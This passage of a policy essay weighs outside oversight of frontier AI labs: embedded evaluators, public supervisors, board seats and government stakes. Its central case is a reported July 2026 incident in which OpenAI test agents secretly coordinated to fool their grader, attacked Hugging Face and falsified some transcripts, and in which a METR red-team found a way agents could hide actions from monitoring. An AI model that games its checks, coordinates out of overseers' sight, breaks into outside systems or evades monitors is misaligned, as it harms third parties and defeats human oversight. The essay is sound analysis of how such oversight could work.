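This kind of reassurance only holds until the models improve, so a lab would soon need another inspection. This also makes publication harder, because a detailed public report could end up in the next model's training data.

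### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of their tasks were mistakenly impossible. Looking for a way to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of this activity concerned ways to fool the program that graded them. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

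The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting. An inspector might have asked in May, when OpenAI's engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic, why supposedly isolated agents were producing it. But inspectors can also fail to ask the right question, as the residents at Davis-Besse did when they saw rust in the filters.

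Other labs had similar, smaller incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. It found them only through this search, which an inspector could have requested earlier. One of Meta's models also compromised another company's systems during a test, according to press reports that Charnock and colleagues cite.

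### Six days on the premises

OpenAI asked METR to investigate its agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher first visited for two days at the end of July. They told OpenAI what was missing from the data, and it invited them back twice in August, the second time to work with more complete data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

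OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it excluded its own handling of the incident, its planned fixes, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than a hundred. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it.

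Even with these limits, the public learned more about the likely purpose of the attack. The Decoder had described it as an attempt to steal test solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the grading program worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a lab that believed The Decoder's explanation might only lock up the answers.

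METR was unusually frank about its own independence. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also wrote that its report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this risk had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything important. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the lab offers no money or jobs. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them access to the banks they examine.

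### Testing OpenAI's monitors

One person from METR and one from Redwood carried out the other assessment at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the investigation of the break-in. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they could read OpenAI's internal code, its monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report for OpenAI estimated how much of the agents' activity the company monitored and considered whether agents could disable the monitoring.

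METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of recent actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR has not checked this claim.

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant would still have been on site to inspect the repair. METR may be able to do so later, because OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors. The public account also came late, appearing on 22 October and describing the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already changing that system during the assessment.

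### Promises in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that he wanted the whole industry to slow down because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require it of other labs.

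Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. METR, the evaluator he named as an example, has similar access but less power, because it can only write reports.

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact with four commitments and no dates. President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would check what the companies did.

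The deadlines were set in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company agreed to hire its external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of that month. By the end of January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a lab could meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet started work.

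### Four agreements at OpenAI

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced its own on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations.

Apollo Research has committed the most time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its team of six, who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth group, Goodfire, is a company that studies the inner workings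 of models. It will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised.

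The criticism is fair. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An employee who notices something odd can look into it, but an assessor with a narrow assignment may have no right to. Nobody would have included the agents' message board in an assignment beforehand.

Still, some of the terms are better than those of the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from talking to employees, Apollo can reveal the refusal, so readers would at least know there was a gap.

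### From evaluator to supervisor

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good argument for letting outsiders in early. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But private evaluators with enough access would meet this need, so it isn't an argument for public supervisors in particular.

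The case for making the overseer a public official is that only a law can make an unwilling lab accept oversight. Charnock and colleagues, who mostly write about private evaluators, concede that a voluntary system exposes well-intentioned companies to lawsuits and bad publicity while shielding those that refuse to take part.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how such a law could work. It would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The supervisors would start with regular reports on the lab's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good practices from one lab to another. If they found serious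 risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the lab's licence.

Wills wrote before the Hugging Face break-in, when the worst risks of AI seemed more speculative. He argued that supervision suits this uncertainty because officials can watch and learn before anyone writes detailed rules. The break-in strengthens the case for watching, but also for giving officials some powers in advance, since it took only a few days and an agency could not have obtained new powers in time.

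Charnock and colleagues focus on where an evaluator's findings should go. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering evidence, uncertainties and recommendations the lab has not yet followed. The lab could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would control the text and disclose whether the removals mattered. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. If neither that person nor the board resolved the worst cases, the evaluator should take them to a government body. This order is sensible for most problems, but an evaluator who discovered AI agents attacking another company could not wait for the board to act.

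They also suggest that a contract could let the lab withdraw from an assessment before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the findings the public most needs. Labs should not be able to block a public supervisor's reports in this way.

### Who can stop the lab?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think evaluators lack three things that make bank supervision work: independent pay, a series of increasingly strong powers, and the authority to stop something. They observed in October that no lab had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

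They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund to which all participating labs contribute and which an independent body manages. Like the fees that banks pay their supervisors, the fund would make it harder for a lab to punish an unwelcome finding by withholding money. Evaluators would also need a right to return, because METR took no fee and worried instead about future access, a problem the fund would not have solved.

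The first power would be to raise a concern with a named senior person at the lab. An unresolved concern would go to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the highest level, someone who does not report to the chief executive could block the start of a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

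With a short list, a lab knows in advance what an outsider can stop. The last item needs careful drafting because both monitoring assessments concerned agents that do ordinary work on a lab's own systems, and those agents would not be useful if the lab kept them in a closed test environment. The list would have to specify whether the supervisor could stop them when their monitoring fails.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract and turning it into law later. They cite the New York clearing house, through which banks examined one another before the United States had a central bank. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. The precedent is weaker than it looks because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another, while a lab that left a safety agreement would lose some reputation but could keep training models.

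They also warn that the idea could be adopted in name only. The exceptions to access may grow until they cover everything important, or the conditions for a stop may be so narrow that they never apply. They test for real supervision by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension, and none of the arrangements at OpenAI passes that test.

Recent legal requirements rely on written reports and private assessors rather than public officials stationed at labs. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators.

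In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five elements that federal legislation should contain. Such a law would turn a promise to host evaluators into a legal duty. But if Congress used the kind of evaluator that Amodei had proposed in September, the evaluators would still be private.

### Secrets

Anyone who can read a lab's code can leak it, and a supervisor who covers several labs would know the secrets of competing companies. Wills acknowledges that this access would make supervisors targets for hackers.

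Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other fields. Inspectors can work on company-owned machines in locked rooms, with access only to what they need for the job. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and a log records every visit. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for some time after they leave. Evaluators under strict rules might be a smaller risk than the lab's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

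These precautions address the fear of leaks well, but some of them would weaken a supervisor. If the lab owns the laptop, logs each search and screens the notes that leave the building, its managers can see what the inspector is looking into. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are not allowed even to warn their staff that an inspector is coming. A public agency would need a secure place on site to keep its own notes.

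Labs may also fear that an evaluator's notes could help somebody sue them. A federal court once ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A private contract cannot guarantee that an evaluator's notes stay confidential, but a statute could protect a supervisor's working papers while requiring a public summary.

### People and pay

Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and an evaluator working inside a lab is unavailable for other tests. Wills concedes that governments usually can't match the industry's salaries, but he hopes that good people will accept less for the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. Some will, but probably not enough to staff every lab with people who understand its newest training methods.

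Money would be a problem even if the government didn't compete with the labs on salary. A team of six, the size of Apollo's, at each of the six companies that signed the accord would require 36 people. If each cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, an invented but not extravagant figure, the total would be $14.4 million a year. The federal centre that assesses AI models receives $10 million a year for all its work. The free credits that METR used in one investigation were worth 4% of the centre's annual budget.

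A levy on the labs could easily pay for this, and the labs might save money too. OpenAI has said the July incident brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Governments could also license private supervisors and have the labs pay them. A United Nations scientific panel includes this among its options, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. This approach would draw on expertise that governments don't have. But letting companies pick their own inspectors worked badly in Gujarat's factories, so the government would have to assign supervisors to the labs.

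### Judging safety from too many logs

Nuclear inspectors can ask how much a fault raises the chance of core damage, and bank examiners can look at a bank's capital. AI has no agreed measure of that kind. Many of Rein's most important conclusions about Anthropic were one expert's estimates, and another expert might have made different ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each lab publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The lab would also state in advance what must be finished before the next big step, such as certain tests and the review of any serious incidents. They propose this instead of a direct safety score, and admit that neither number shows that a model is safe. But a supervisor can tell more easily whether a test has been completed than whether a model is dangerous, and a lab would find the judgment about the test harder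 to dispute.

Supervisors could also start with what they can count, including the share of agents' activity that a lab monitors, which Rein and Kaufman tried to estimate at OpenAI. But supervisors who only count could repeat the mistake of the Wells Fargo examiners, who never tested the complaints themselves.

The volume of material was also a problem for METR's team, which received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the July incident and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The team also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, and that a little of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

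No number of inspectors could read everything, but they can follow up warnings, read a random sample, and test whether the monitoring catches what it should. Falsified log entries are a harder problem, because an inspector who samples an altered log will be misled. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the system watching an agent should write the record, never the agent itself. Checking that a lab does this would be a good first job for a supervisor with engineering skills.

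### Too much discretion

A supervisor allowed to act on suspicion alone could use that power against a lab out of personal hostility. Wills accepts that broad discretion is in tension with the rule of law, that labs may not know how to comply, and that supervisors could gradually expand into matters that other regulators handle better.

The supervisor's authority to stop a lab's actions especially needs limits. A law could list the actions a supervisor can stop, require written reasons, and give the lab a fast appeal. The supervisor would have more freedom in deciding what to inspect than in deciding what to forbid, because reading the wrong log wastes an afternoon, while wrongly halting a training run could cost a lab a great deal of money.

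Officials will sometimes misjudge an unfamiliar technology and hold back something useful, as labs will reasonably object. Short initial stops that lapse unless the agency produces more evidence would limit the harm from such mistakes while still letting the agency act in the first days of an incident.

### Inspectors who answer to the White House

All these proposals assume that the supervisor's employer is trustworthy. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its new reporting line to the White House has put its independence in doubt.

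ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a weak institution. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

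In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for the change. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs.

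Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. The reports don't show that this has happened. But Kratsios attended the meeting at which the six companies agreed their deadlines with the administration, which wants America to lead in AI. Officials who report to him would be judging the safety of companies he is negotiating with, and they might feel pressure to soften a finding even if nobody asked them to.

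The federal centre's silence makes this worse, because outsiders can't compare what it found with what the government did. In October 2026 the public could read an account of flaws in OpenAI's monitoring by METR, a private group that depended on the lab's permission, but there was no comparable report from the centre.

A statute could give the head of a supervisory agency a fixed term, fund the agency through a levy, and require it to publish its findings on a set schedule, with the lab's secrets removed. The publication requirement may be the most useful of these. A president can find ways around a fixed term, as the quick turnover at CAISI suggests, although its head has no fixed term. But Congress and the press can easily notice when a quarterly report doesn't appear.

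## What boards have known and done at AI labs

A government that couldn't rely on its own agency to speak freely might seek a board seat instead. No leading American lab has a government director, so the best guide to what one could see and do is the experience of the labs' own directors. OpenAI's board is the most instructive case because in 2023 it used the strongest power a board has, firing the chief executive, and he was reinstated within days.

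### Five days in November

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

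Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, heard the news only minutes before the public. It soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

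The board acted within its legal rights, but OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, who could work elsewhere. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. The directors said too little to give doubtful employees a reason to side with them. Aghion and Tirole trace real authority to information, but at OpenAI the staff had it because they could leave.

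A government director could have given OpenAI's board some political influence. But the government couldn't have made the engineers stay, and its director would have had a duty of confidentiality to the company just when staff were demanding reasons. Microsoft changed the outcome without a board seat. It later joined the new board as a non-voting observer, then gave up that role in July 2024 while regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI.

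### What the directors had not heard

Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

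Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, without the approval of the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Hagey wrote that nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour OpenAI board meeting, and that the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out.

OpenAI's new board disputed that safety was behind the dismissal. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because their relationship with Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Both accounts could be right, because a director can stop trusting what an executive says about safety processes without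 believing that any particular product is dangerous.

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose went to trial in the spring of 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses, including one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's claims were about the charity, so the verdict doesn't settle how much Altman had told the board.

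Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will tell a tough board less. Toner's account fits that prediction, but the directors may instead have become tougher because they discovered what they had missed.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI now gives a few directors a narrower power that is easier to use. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. When OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation a year later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, made the committee's powers one of their conditions for not objecting.

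The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main terms. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

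That last term would help a government director, who could vote to delay a model's release on safety grounds without weighing the cost to investors. Another director could still oppose the delay, sincerely arguing that humanity benefits from getting the model sooner.

The terms also include an unusually broad observer right. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any other information they get about safety and security. On paper, this is about as much access as a government observer could want, but Kolter represents the nonprofit, and neither state has an official at the meetings.

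The states got less direct access to OpenAI. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California. The office can hire experts to study such a change at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI also promised "timely information" about its operations, but the memorandum does not specifically require it to report incidents or upcoming releases.

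### Two delays

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board had tried in 2023 and failed. Kolter has since provided some evidence of success. He testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

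These are the clearest public examples of a board-level body changing a lab's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony but notes that little is known about when or why the committee acted. It is hard to judge how much the delays hurt OpenAI, and so how much resistance the committee has overcome, without knowing whether they lasted two days or two months. Inspectors also cause informal delays like these, by asking for more before they are satisfied.

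The coalition doubts that the committee has the means to do much more. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" at the trial. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board. The coalition says six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of those six, who joined in July 2026, run banks that are OpenAI customers.

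OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026, about a month and a half before the deadline, it had not named one. A government director would have few natural allies on a board like this, but one who brought a couple of engineers as staff might quickly become its best-informed member.

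### July 2026, seen from the boardroom

OpenAI has published so much about the Hugging Face incident that it is a good test of how much a director would have seen. One team noticed the first signs in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

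On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident because the agents had crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and they let the cybersecurity evaluations resume. If one technical team hadn't told another about the message board in five weeks, it is unlikely to have been mentioned in the papers prepared for the board of directors.

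Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, it said that the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new controls and their effects (OpenAI, 2026).

The power to halt releases would have been little use anyway, because the model that drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California's memorandum also provides for the committee to have a wider "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This right might cover internal tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it. A government negotiating for a veto should insist that it explicitly cover internal use.

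OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director who had asked in the spring for a list of everything that ran unmonitored, and had kept asking, might have got that gap closed.

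Boards can also make a company write its rules before it needs them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, dates from April 2025 and left the safeguards for the most dangerous models to a later update. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded preliminarily that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking, and announced that it would update the framework. A board could have set a deadline for writing the missing safeguards, rather than just pointing out the gap as an inspector could have.

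A board is too slow to respond once AI agents are loose. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Directors can help most by making sure beforehand that the person on duty has the authority to stop an expensive run and won't suffer for using it.

The slower decisions that followed look more like ones a board would make. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet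 the bar". The committee may have pressed for the delay or only been told about it.

### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

The memorandum let California ask for a meeting with OpenAI's senior staff every quarter, but in September 2026 the state also opened an investigation. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

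These are allegations, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Still, the episode allows a fair comparison of two ways for a state to get information. A government director on the board who asked for a list of incidents would probably have got one, perhaps months earlier, but could not have told the public what was on it. Bonta, who has the power to investigate, got a number and put it in a court filing. He can also ask a judge to order changes, though that will be slow.

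### Anthropic's trustees

In 2023, Anthropic announced a safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they elect is designed to grow to a majority. The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

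The trustees' influence is indirect. They can choose directors who care about safety, and a majority of such directors could replace the chief executive. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that would significantly alter the company. But unlike the OpenAI committee, the trust cannot halt a release. Under the safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether a model with dangerous abilities had adequate safeguards. They had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust before going ahead, which gave the trustees time to object.

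A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experimental design, which is reasonable, but investors are the people most likely to lose patience with a trust that slowed the company down.

Given both designs, the company's own board may be the wrong place for a government appointee. A member of OpenAI's nonprofit board has a duty to the mission and could also sit on the committee that can stop releases. At Anthropic, a government-nominated trustee would help choose several directors without having a director's duty to shareholders. Neither lab has offered a government such a position. The independent board committees planned under the White House accord would consist of the companies' own directors.

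### A stake without a seat

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were considering government ownership of part of the AI labs, and spoke of making the public "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) noted that the details were not final. In July the talks were still at an early stage and a 5% stake was under discussion, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026).

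In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics.

These press accounts describe who would own the shares and who would get the money, but they mention no board seats, votes or rights to information in either plan. A bill or a final contract could add them. At OpenAI, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most new kinds of share that carry a vote on directors. A government could therefore own half of OpenAI's ordinary shares and still be unable to name a director without the nonprofit's agreement or a new law.

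OpenAI has not said whether the 5% would be new shares or existing ones, which might come from the nonprofit. The nonprofit owns roughly a quarter of the company, so giving away the 5% would reduce its wealth by about a fifth. It would keep control of the company, because that control rests on separate shares.

### Who gains from going faster

The best argument for a government board seat is that it gives the government a say in decisions an inspector rarely influences. Directors approve the budget, so they can ask how much computing power goes to safety research and how much to the next model. They also choose the chief executive and can decide that a lab should grow more slowly even if nobody has broken a rule. A resident inspector can get a gap in the monitoring closed, but has no standing to say that the company is attempting too much at once.

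OpenAI's history supports only part of this argument. The board's greatest formal power was choosing the chief executive, but when four directors used it together, their decision lasted less than a week. A single government appointee would be less likely to succeed. The committee's smaller power to delay releases has worked better, perhaps because a delay harms staff and investors far less than losing Altman would have. A board's influence over budgets and written safety policies probably falls somewhere in between. Both matter a great deal, and changes to them seldom provoke a revolt, but there is no public case of an outside director at a lab changing either for safety reasons.

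The main objection to a government board seat applies when the seat comes with shares, because a shareholder gains when the company moves quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. If stopping a release cut the company's value by 1%, the public fund holding that stake would lose around $430 million, or 43 times the annual budget of the federal AI testing centre.

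That would still be a trivial sum to the Treasury. Voters may be the bigger problem. A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth roughly $330 for each of about 130 million American households, which few people would fight for. Sanders's plan could give the government far more say over the labs, but its 50% stake in OpenAI alone would be worth about $3,300 per household. A president who wanted to halt a training run would then have to explain to every household why its share had fallen.

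Even without shares, a government has reasons to want fast AI development, including tax revenue, military advantage and the race with China, so refusing a stake wouldn't make it neutral. But a government stake and a public board seat don't have to go together. A public fund could hold non-voting shares under managers who have no contact with the safety regulator, and a law or the company's charter could create a board seat for someone with no financial interest in the share price.
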